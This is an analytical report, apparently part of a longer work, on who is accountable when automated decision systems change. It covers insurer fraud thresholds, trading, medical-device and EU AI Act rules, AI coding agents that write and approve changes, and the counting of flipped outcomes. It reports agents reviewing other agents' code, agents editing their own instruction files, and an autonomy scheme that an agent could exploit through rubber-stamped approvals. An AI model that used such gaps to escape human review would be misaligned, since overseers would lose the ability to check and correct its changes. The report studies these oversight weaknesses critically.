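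If insurance had a similar rule, the head of claims who wanted a lower fraud threshold and the person who led the technical work would both have to register. The consultant who suggested 0.75 would not have to, but the employee who directed the consultant might. The insurer could no longer answer every question about the threshold with "the system", because at least one qualified employee would be responsible for it.

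However, FINRA's rule requires people to register but doesn't require a firm to list each modification with the name of the person responsible, so an investigator looking into a bad trade would still need the firm's change records. RTS 6 requires those records but no exam. Combining the two rules would do more to connect a meta-decision to a person than either does alone.

FINRA's registration rule might not have saved Knight Capital. FINRA exempts a router that only passes orders along, but Knight's router also split large orders into smaller ones, so it would probably have counted as an algorithm. The rule would then have covered whoever led its development, but probably not the technician who missed the eighth server, and a securities exam doesn't teach people how to deploy code. FINRA expected better education to prevent some trading problems, including inaccurate orders and weak risk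 controls. The SEC agreed that this might happen but did not estimate the effect in its order.

A license can also make it easy to blame one employee for a failure that many people contributed to. FINRA partly guards against this by holding the firm responsible for what its algorithms do, whoever designed them, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the registered developer or the software vendor.

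### Change plans for medical devices

A manufacturer may need to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it significantly changes an authorized medical device. This is awkward for manufacturers that expect to retrain their software every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of future changes authorized along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes these changes as "pre-authorized". The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and released the current version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025).

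The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. Suppose a company sells software that gives each chest X-ray a score and marks it as urgent if the score exceeds 0.60. Its plan might contain the following:

1. A description of the planned changes. The company may set the threshold anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing each change. The company will test a new threshold on 5,000 X-rays that it did not use to build the software, and will release it only if the software marks at least 95% of the urgent ones.
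3. An assessment of the impact. A lower threshold finds more urgent cases but gives radiologists more false alarms, and the company explains how it will keep those to a safe level.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can move the threshold to 0.55 without a new application, as long as it follows the method. A move to 0.45 would fall outside the plan. The FDA assesses the range and the test, and the company assesses each change within them. None of the plan's three parts is a list of the people who will make the changes.

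The FDA's page on the guidance doesn't give the number of devices that have such a plan.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea across many industries. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The act distinguishes between providers, usually the companies that develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organizations that use them. Providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

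Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system goes on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects either the system's compliance with the requirements or the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. Under the same provision, changes to a system that keeps learning while in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

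Both conditions must hold, so a change the provider properly planned for doesn't count as substantial, no matter how many people it affects. This gives the provider a reason to plan broadly. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) calls the breadth of the first assessment a "strategic choice" because it determines who must reassess the system later. He adds that a planned change must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

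Under Article 25(1), a deployer or another third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). In one of Schnurr's hypothetical examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. The retailer would probably become the tool's provider.

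Under the amended Article 25(2), in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. It specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require a hiring tool's log entries to show the threshold in force, the system version or the person who last changed it. The provider's technical documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible,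 including those for changes determined in advance. The signatures identify who tested a change, but not necessarily who wanted it.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build on, have a separate code of practice. It calls on them to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These roles should make it easier to find out who is responsible for a model's large-scale risks, but probably not who approved an update that made a retailer's hiring tool slightly stricter.

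As of December 2026, the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

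Official advice is also incomplete. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission published draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk, but they are not strictly binding. In June, Schnurr wrote that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### A lower cut-off and a silent update

None of these rules would apply to the hypothetical insurer's change from 0.80 to 0.75. The insurer is not a bank, a trading firm or a device manufacturer. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not fraud checks on claims, and its entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud. Even if the insurer were based in Paris, it could make the change and refuse 120,000 more people a year without a conformity assessment.

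Readers can still compare the rules by applying each one to an equivalent change in an industry it covers. In one example, a firm moves a cut-off slightly, which alters the outcome of many cases. In the other, a vendor replaces a model without telling its customers.

| Rule | Slightly lower cut-off | Vendor's silent update | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026, not enforceable) | Unclear, because the bank may not regard the cut-off as part of the model | Monitoring may detect it; generative models excluded | Recommended for key activities |
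| RTS 6 (in force) | Caught if material | Firm can review it only if it finds out | Yes, for each material change |
| US registration rule (in force) | Caught if FINRA treats it as a change to the strategy's logic | Vendor's staff exempt; a registered employee must monitor the algorithm | Yes, but no list of changes |
| FDA change plan (available now) | No new application if the plan covers it | No new application if the manufacturer's plan covers it | Not one of the plan's three parts |
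| EU AI Act (listed uses from December 2027) | Unclear | Depends on what the provider planned for | On test reports |

Only RTS 6 clearly requires a firm to name both who made a particular change and who approved it, and only if the firm recognizes the change as material. None of the rules makes assessment or recording depend on how many case outcomes a change flips.

Schnurr considers both situations under the AI Act. In the first, the retailer's personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers its shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. He notes that this may change the system's risks even though nobody has altered its code or training data, but he leaves open whether the modification is substantial. In the second, the vendor installs a newer general-purpose model that makes the tool considerably more or less accurate. Whether that modification is substantial depends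 on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines to address both situations.

If the Commission decided that lowering the cut-off was a substantial modification, the retailer would become the tool's provider and need a new conformity assessment for changing one number. That would be excessive for most adjustments, so officials have good reason to interpret the term narrowly. But under a narrow interpretation, the retailer would have no duty to assess the change as a substantial modification. It would be more proportionate to require the retailer to rerun past applications with the new cut-off before adopting it, and to record how many decisions changed and who accepted that number.

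A silent update by a vendor is a problem even where the law is clear. RTS 6 requires a review before a material change, which is impossible if the vendor has already made the change. The monitoring that the US bank guidance recommends can help only after the update.

Article 25(4) may be the AI Act's most useful provision here. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model or other component, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text doesn't mention notice of updates, but a provider could reasonably insist on it, since it can hardly decide whether a model change is a substantial modification if it doesn't know about the change. A small provider may find this difficult to negotiate with a large AI developer.

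### Whether advance approval hides the decision

There are strong practical reasons to approve changes in advance. If a manufacturer had to submit a new application each time it retrained its software, it would probably retrain less often, leaving patients with an outdated version. Idaho's failure to recalibrate its care budgets did similar harm. A good plan also requires the manufacturer to choose its tests before it has a new version, which makes it harder to pick a test because the new version passes it.

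Schnurr warns that making the AI Act's test too sensitive would burden many companies that merely use AI. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published his paper, gave it support or input. Those companies would benefit from light regulation, but his examples include some of the better evidence against relying on plans.

In one example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first vendor retrains its model under an approved plan. This makes the model more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the third system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. A reviewer who approved the first vendor's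 plan after looking only at that vendor's system would not have seen this danger.

Critics of advance approval can also point to how much choice it leaves the insurer. Suppose a regulator allowed the insurer to set its fraud threshold anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85. If the scores in that range were evenly spread, about 360,000 claims a year would fall within it. The regulator would have decided that the insurer could pay or refuse those claims, and whoever later set the threshold would decide which ones to pay. An investigator would need a record of both decisions, but setting the threshold might look like routine maintenance.

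How serious this is depends on who approves the range. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before accepting it. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems on the list of high-risk uses will carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the company that wants a broad range will also approve it. A regulator may inspect the documents later, but by then the system may have decided thousands of cases.

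Advance approval therefore seems justified for changes whose effects a company has to measure and keep within a limit. A range of thresholds is a poor limit, because the same step of 0.05 might affect 50 claims in one part of the range and 120,000 in another. A plan could instead let the insurer change up to 0.5% of outcomes, or 50,000 claims a year, without further approval. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would then need a new decision by a named person. The insurer would have to count changed outcomes from the version the regulator originally approved. Otherwise, it could make three changes of 40,000 claims each and refuse the same 120,000 people without further approval.

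## AI agents write, approve and trigger changes, 2025 to 2026

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to record who made each material change and who approved it. Those names are less informative when software devised the change. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by editing code or settings. Facebook's tools already made many of its configuration changes in 2015, but they followed rules that engineers had written. An agent can choose a change that nobody specified, then write, test and deploy it.

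Coding agents usually record their work in version control. They save edits in commits, each with a message describing the changes. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the main version of the software, and whoever merges it accepts the proposal.

### How many changes agents start

Published figures for AI's share of changes range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because they count different things.

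Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its infrastructure, up from under 3% six months earlier. An earlier Vercel page, *Agentic Infrastructure*, put the share at over 30% and attributed three-quarters of those deployments to Claude Code. The announcement doesn't define a deployment. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the count includes previews, the trial copies developers look at before a release, and that agents generate a lot of them. The figure therefore shows how often agents start deployments, not how much of the software in public use came from agents. Vercel launched products for agents the same day, so it had a reason to choose an impressive measure.

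Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, gives a figure of under 1% in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on data from 22,000 developers up to March 2026. It counted only pull requests that an agent wrote and submitted without a person initiating the work. If a developer asked an agent to fix a bug and the agent then deployed the fix, Vercel would presumably count it and Faros would not.

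*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,226 established open-source projects and found that about 6% of commits from June 2025 to August 2026 carried the signature of one of five coding agents. The paper calls this a lower bound, partly because its rules could not identify commits by OpenAI's Codex. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks the public output of coding agents, reports that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

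Like Facebook's totals, these figures don't count meta-decisions. Most also omit changes made outside version control. For example, an agent could lower a fraud threshold on an administrator's screen without opening a pull request.

Faros also reports that merges without any review, by a person or an AI, rose 31.3%. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It is unclear whether the share of merges that went unreviewed rose or only their number. If the share rose by 31.3%, a team that had merged 10% of its pull requests unreviewed would now merge about 13% that way. If the figure refers to the number, part of the increase could come from the 16.2% rise in all merges per developer. The comparison can't show that AI caused the rise, and Faros has a commercial interest in persuading managers that they need better measurements.

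### Half a million lines in eleven days

Even when a person reviews a very large change, they can't read much of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, which finished the first draft of the rewrite in about two days. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compilation errors. A person would have to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to get through the original code once in 11 days.

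A supervisor in this position has to rely on tests, summaries and samples. Those methods suit a code translation, because the new program can be compared with the old one, but a policy change has no such reference. If an agent lowered the fraud threshold while rewriting the insurer's claims software, that change could be one line in half a million.

### Marks that tie a change to an AI

An investigator who wants to know whether an AI wrote a change can look for several marks:

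| Mark | Who writes it | Can it be missing? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author line in the commit message | The coding tool, or a person by hand | Yes, and anyone can add a false one | Somebody or some program added the line |
| Separate agent account | The code-hosting site, when an agent uses its own login | Yes, if the agent works through a developer's account | The change came through that account |
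| Signed commit | Software that has access to a private cryptographic key | Yes, unless the project rejects unsigned commits | Someone or something with the key signed exactly this content |
| Model version and prompt | The agent's software or the release system | Yes | What that software recorded about the request |

By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line to commits that includes a model identifier such as claude-opus-4. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits with this line from 13 months of public activity. But Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code users can replace the line with any text, and that users of Cursor, another coding tool, can turn off the equivalent line.

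A commit's co-author line can also be false. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gained a setting in March 2026 that credits its AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author. The setting was off by default until a product manager proposed changing the default to "all" and a colleague merged the change on 16 April. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Copilot then received credit even on commits by developers who had disabled the editor's AI features. The editor added the line after the developer finished the commit, so nobody could remove it beforehand. The new default came without a release note and put a false co-author into many developers' change records. Microsoft reversed it after complaints.

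A separate account for the agent is harder to fake, but it shows only which agent acted, not who asked it to. Some agents work through the developer's own identity and, as Amplifying puts it, leave nothing public to attribute.

A valid signature shows that the commit hasn't changed since it was signed. It doesn't show that the key's owner wrote or read the commit, because an agent running on a developer's computer may be able to sign with the developer's key.

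The prompt may be the most informative of these records because it can show whether a person or the agent chose a setting. If the insurer's analyst told an agent to "set the fraud threshold to 0.75", the analyst chose the number, but if the prompt was "reduce fraud losses", the agent did. Even a complete prompt doesn't include the analyst's later edits to the agent's draft.

### How often people disclose AI's part

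Because these marks are optional, the rate of disclosure depends on each project's rules as well as on how much its developers use AI. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 19 scientific software projects, 11 of them in quantum computing. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project among the other eight. All eight of those projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects do. One person can also distort the rate. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

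Open-source projects differ on whether contributors should disclose AI involvement in a change. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, analyzed the instruction files that popular projects write for agents. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. Among those with rules on pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it. The figures are approximate because AI models classified the rules and agreed with each other more than with the human reviewer. A project might prohibit disclosure because it wants the person who submits a change to answer for it, whatever tools that person used, rather than to conceal the use of AI.

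*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found one project that requires every contributor to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". This scale is more useful than a name in a co-author line. However, the study could not determine whether contributors follow disclosure rules.

Software can't reliably identify agents' commits without signatures. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits and trained programs to recognize the agents' work. At the actual rate of agent commits, only a third of the commits the best program flagged came from agents. The strongest clue was the length of the commit message, since Claude Code typically wrote 73 words and people wrote 10. A developer could remove much of the evidence by shortening the message.

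### Four ways to approve an AI's draft

Knowing that an AI wrote a change still leaves open what people contributed. The insurer's threshold could reach 0.75, or not, in several ways:

| Arrangement | What happens at the insurer | Names in the change record |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person reviews | The head of claims checks the effect on past claims and settles on 0.78 | Head of claims |
| AI drafts, a person clicks approve | The head of claims accepts 0.75 in ten seconds | Head of claims |
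| AI drafts, AI reviews | A second agent checks the draft and accepts 0.75 | The agents' accounts, if they have any |
| A system tunes itself | An agent with orders to limit fraud losses resets the threshold every week | The agent's account, if it has one |

There is good evidence that people sometimes review changes written by AI agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had gone through further changes, such as bug fixes. They also describe a maintainer who closed a proposal to add 8,770 lines because it looked AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the record doesn't show which of them was right.

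Approval without much thought is harder to document. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. They may have grown careless or learned which agents' work to trust. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), describes the shift in behavior as possibly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

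In a rare admission, the employee who approved the VS Code default apologized for turning the feature on without sufficient scrutiny, according to It's FOSS. A colleague, not an AI, had submitted the change, but without the apology its approval would have looked like any other.

In the Bun project, AI checked AI's work. Each commit went through two adversarial reviews, at a speed only software could have managed. Agents also repair each other's work. Amplifying examined 519 pull requests in which CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, proposed automatic fixes. At least 81 followed work that credited another agent, and projects merged 57 of those. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents were the only recorded reviewers for 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review. People were the only recorded reviewers for 8.1%, and both took part in the rest.

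For self-tuning, the closest well-documented case is the instruction files, which work much like a system prompt for coding agents. Zarzycki found AI marks on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched these files, so agents often help edit the instructions that they or other agents will follow. The marks don't show which words an agent wrote or whether a person had asked for them. An instruction file also differs from a live threshold for refusing claims. At the insurer, a person would have chosen the target for fraud losses but not the threshold of 0.75.

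Studies disagree about how often agent-written pull requests are merged without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged agent-written pull requests in July and August 2026. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports 44.3% of 230 for May and June, and a median of 11 minutes from opening to merging for OpenAI's Codex.

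The disagreement arises partly because the developer who asked the agent for the change can be counted either as a reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code. Nobody else examined the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones.

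### Whether a hurried approver decides

Suppose the head of claims receives 30 AI-drafted requests one morning and takes ten seconds to approve the one that changes the threshold to 0.75. There are strong reasons to say the head of claims made this decision. The insurer gave the head of claims the authority to refuse, and the threshold would not have changed without the approval. Managers have long signed off on work they hadn't checked line by line. Excusing hasty approvals would also give approvers a reason to hurry.

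*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, should have a named person attached to it, so that responsibility isn't lost when a committee shares it. The paper also calls for a record of who challenged the decision beforehand, and warns that "the name is decoration" if the record can't change anything.

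Their definition of control supports the other side. A person has control, they write, if he or she can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by failing to do so. In ten seconds, the head of claims can stop the change but has almost no chance of detecting that it will lead to refusals for 120,000 more people a year. Voss, a software blogger, points out that an auditor who reads that somebody approved a change can't tell whether the approval came from deliberation or a scheduling rule. Voss also cites research presented in 2024 in which 64.7% of pull requests received approval without any comments, so agents did not create this problem.

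The distinction between author and approver resolves much of the disagreement. The head of claims approved the new threshold and should answer for it. But if they would have approved 0.70 or 0.78 just as readily, the AI chose the number, and the change record should name it as the author. The insurer is also responsible, because it sent one person more requests than anyone could assess.

### Identities, registers and earned autonomy

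Naming an AI as the author of a change requires a way to tell one agent from another. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that software accounts and keys outnumber those of people by more than 80 to 1 in large organizations. They favor giving each agent a cryptographic identity tied to the program rather than to an employee, and access that expires when a task ends. They also describe a model that records every delegation from one agent to another. The US standards agency NIST began a project on agent identity in 2026.

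A protocol from Google already has each agent publish an "agent card" that states its capabilities and how it proves its identity. An organization could build a fuller register by adding each agent's owner, model, instructions and permissions, and by keeping the old entries. An investigator who found an agent's account in the change record for 2 March could then look up who was responsible for the agent and what it was allowed to do that day.

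Better identification would not prevent every failure. Kurtz and Krawiecka blame the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 on an "ungoverned automated agent", but CrowdStrike easily found out what had sent the faulty update and needed a staged release instead.

Some vendors limit what their agents can do. Vercel gives its agent a separate identity and read-only access by default, and the agent recommends fixes for a person to approve. Cursor's deployment monitor can propose undoing a release but does not undo it automatically, according to Amplifying.

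Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose letting agents earn more freedom in software releases:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Requirement for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| 1 | Act after a person approves | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
| 2 | Act alone within narrow limits, such as undoing a release that has reached no more than 20% of traffic | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |
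| 3 | Act alone under continuous audit, with an off switch | None |

The requirement for leaving tier 1 has a weakness. If approvers approve everything without checking it, the agent will reach 100% agreement and gain the right to act without them. The final requirement is also less strict than it looks, because an agent that breaks a policy in one deployment out of 50 still has about a 13% chance of completing 100 deployments without a violation.

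In the same design, an agent may carry out some actions without approval if its confidence score exceeds 0.8. Whoever sets that threshold decides how many later changes a person will see, so the threshold needs its own change record.

Baqar and colleagues describe an eight-week trial on a web dashboard, but they label the results "anonymized/simulated", so the results are weak evidence that the scheme works in a real company. The trial was also scheduled to go only as far as tier 2. Their log has useful fields, including the model, the policy version, the agent's proposal and whether a person overrode it. But a log that an agent can alter is not independent evidence of what the agent did.

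### AI as an indirect cause

AI can also lead to a change that it neither writes nor approves. In November 2026, a network outage hit the US National Security Agency. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) reports that the director of national intelligence and other sources traced the outage to the patching of flaws in the programming language PHP. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that federal officials and lawmakers thought a rush to fix flaws found by AI had probably contributed to several outages that month.

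Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things*, reports that a congressional official said organizations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle. These early explanations, some from unnamed people, are much less detailed than Cloudflare's account of its own outage.

If they are right, the change record for such a patch could correctly name its author, approver and executor without mentioning AI. A co-author line would not help, because it identifies who wrote the patch, not who found the flaw. The insurer could mention the AI's role in the reason for the change, for example "fixes a flaw found by an AI scan", which would explain the urgency without making the AI the decider. People still choose how many patches to install at once, although waiting gives attackers more time to find the same flaws.

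## Measuring who decides when changes are counted

A change record can correctly name the author, approver and executor of every change without showing how much each of them decided, because one edit may change the outcome of no cases and another may change 120,000. To measure this, an organization has to link its change record to its decision log, count the cases whose outcome each change altered, and choose which role to credit.

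### Joining the two records

Suppose the invented insurer now gets its fraud scores from a vendor's language model, which reads each claim under the insurer's prompt. The model, the prompt, the business rules and the threshold can all affect the outcome. The insurer numbers each combination of the four, and its software stamps that number on every claim it decides:

| Claim | Date | Fraud score | Outcome | Version |
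|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041877 | 1 March | 0.77 | Paid | 40 |
| 2093315 | 3 March | 0.77 | Refused | 41 |

Another table lists the contents of each version and the change that created it:

| Version | In force from | Model | Prompt | Rules | Threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 January | 7 | 13 | 22 | 0.80 | CH-291 |
| 41 | 2 March | 7 | 13 | 22 | 0.75 | CH-318 |

An investigator can now trace claim 2093315 to version 41, version 41 to change ticket CH-318, and the ticket to the analyst who chose 0.75 and the head of claims who approved it. The investigator can also start from the ticket and list every claim decided under version 41.

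The software that decides the claim should write the version stamp when it makes the decision. If staff fill it in later from a release calendar, they will record the wrong version for some claims, since two versions often run side by side during a staged release. Even a stamp written on time can miss a change if the vendor silently updates the model but keeps its name. Detecting that requires an outside check, such as log-probability tracking.

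A stamp also doesn't show whether the change affected the decision on a particular claim. Every claim from 2 March on is stamped 41, but version 40 would have decided nearly all of them the same way.

### Counting flipped cases

The effect of a change is the number of cases it flips:

F = the number of cases i for which f_new(xᵢ) ≠ f_old(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is all the information the system had about case i when it decided, and f_old(xᵢ) and f_new(xᵢ) are the outcomes under the two versions. Dividing F by the number of cases gives the share D that the *RADE* framework recommends measuring.

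The insurer can calculate F for a new threshold from its log, but for a new model or prompt it needs to replay past claims. The replay should use each claim file as it stood on the day of the decision, since later additions such as a police report or an appeal could distort the comparison. Payments and letters should be switched off during the replay.

A random sample is usually enough to estimate how many decisions a change alters. If 120 of 10,000 randomly chosen claims get a different decision, the best estimate for 10 million claims is 120,000, plus or minus about 21,000. That margin covers only random sampling error, so a sample from a quiet month could still mislead the insurer about a stormy one.

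The replay should cover the whole system, not just the part that changed. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined question-answering systems in which a search component finds passages for a language model to read. In one test, a new search component failed to find useful passages for 143 questions where the old one had succeeded. The final answer went from right to wrong for only 24 of them (16.8%), because the system had already been answering the other 119 incorrectly. An insurer that counted changed fraud scores instead of changed outcomes would overestimate the effect of an update in the same way.

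### Swap sets, churn and negative flips

Lenders have counted flipped cases for years and call them the "swap set." Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) describes how a lender compares an old scorecard with its replacement. "Swap-ins" are customers only the new model would approve, and "swap-outs" are customers only the old one would approve. *Selling a Credit Score*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the swap set as the applicants on whom the two approval decisions differ, so its size is F.

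Lenders mainly use the method to improve their loan books. In Experian's example, the new model cuts the share of bad accounts from 8.3% to 4.9%. A regulator could use the same list to count the people who lost access to credit because of the switch, but only if the lender keeps the list and links it to the decision to switch.

Replacing one credit score with another can move people across a cut-off that has not changed. Equifax is phasing out a score that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used in its research, so the bank switched to a competing one, VantageScore 4.0. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology Update*, report that half of borrowers' scores moved by less than 20 points, and that about 85% of those below 620 on the old score were also below 620 on the new one. The researchers reasonably call this a close match for their purposes, but if a lender made the same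 switch and kept a cut-off of 620, about 15% of the borrowers who had been below it would now score 620 or above.

Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals* gives a much smaller figure. It compared VantageScore 4.0 with the older FICO Classic score on 44.7 million mortgages and found that about 1% fell into materially different risk classes. That count leaves out people whose scores moved only a few points but crossed a cut-off. It also leaves out people whom lenders refused, because the data cover only existing mortgages. VantageScore hosts the report, which favors its product.

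Machine-learning researchers use "churn" to mean the share of cases on which two models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that we can infer little about churn from a model's accuracy. If one model is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%, they could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases, which for the insurer means 100,000 to 1.9 million claims. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that even training the same model twice can produce churn, because training involves random choices.

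A "negative flip" is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Counting negative flips requires knowing the right answer, but computing F does not. This difference matters to an insurer, which may never learn whether a claim it refused was honest.

Rates for language models vary enormously. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in up to more than 60% of cases in some updates. It found many of them in summarization, where the measure of quality is sensitive to small changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task closer to an insurer's. They asked models to grade, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search query, and kept the prompt fixed while they changed the model. Comparing the grades with people's, they found these losses under a simple prompt, as shares of all the graded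 pairs:

| Old model | New model | Correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

GPT-4o Mini had been right on about 58% of the pairs, and its successor got nearly half of those wrong. The Llama update was a clear improvement, with 21.8% of grades going from wrong to right and 6.7% from right to wrong, but this means at least 28.5% of the grades changed. The real total was probably higher, because a wrong grade can also become a different wrong grade. Choosing among four grades leaves more room for change than choosing between "pay" and "refuse", so an insurer shouldn't expect the same rates.

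Predicting which cases will flip and replaying only those would save money. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible predictors on six updates of small open models, including the new model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' predictions. No signal was best everywhere. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while signals that compared the two versions were more often helpful for code and harder mathematics. An insurer could use such signals to choose claims for a closer look, but it couldn't skip the replay.

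### Dividing up the insurer's year

Suppose the insurer makes four changes and counts the claims that each one flips over a year. All the figures are invented, and no claim flips because of more than one change:

| Change | Author | Approver | Flipped claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud threshold lowered to 0.75 | Analyst | Head of claims | 120,000 |
| New version of the vendor's model | Vendor | Nobody at the insurer | 300,000 |
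| Edited prompt | AI agent | Claims manager | 45,000 |
| New rule on late claims | Committee | Committee | 35,000 |

Of the 500,000 flips, 155,000 (31%) came from changes written by people at the insurer, 300,000 (60%) from changes written by the vendor and 45,000 (9%) from changes written by the AI agent. People at the insurer approved the changes behind 200,000 flips (40%), and no one inside the organization approved the changes behind the other 60%. The decision log lists "System" as the decision-maker for all 10 million claims.

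Both counts are correct, so the insurer could tell a regulator that a person had approved every change it made itself, and a critic could point out that the vendor and the AI had written the changes behind 69% of the flips. An organization that publishes only one of these numbers can choose the more flattering one, so it should publish both and say which role each one measures.

The approver count also depends on what qualifies as approval. If a manager chose an alias and thereby agreed to whatever model the vendor supplied, the insurer could count that manager as the approver of the vendor's 300,000 flips. People would then have approved 100% of the flips. That definition of approval is too loose, because the manager had never seen the new version. A separate category for standing consent would be more accurate.

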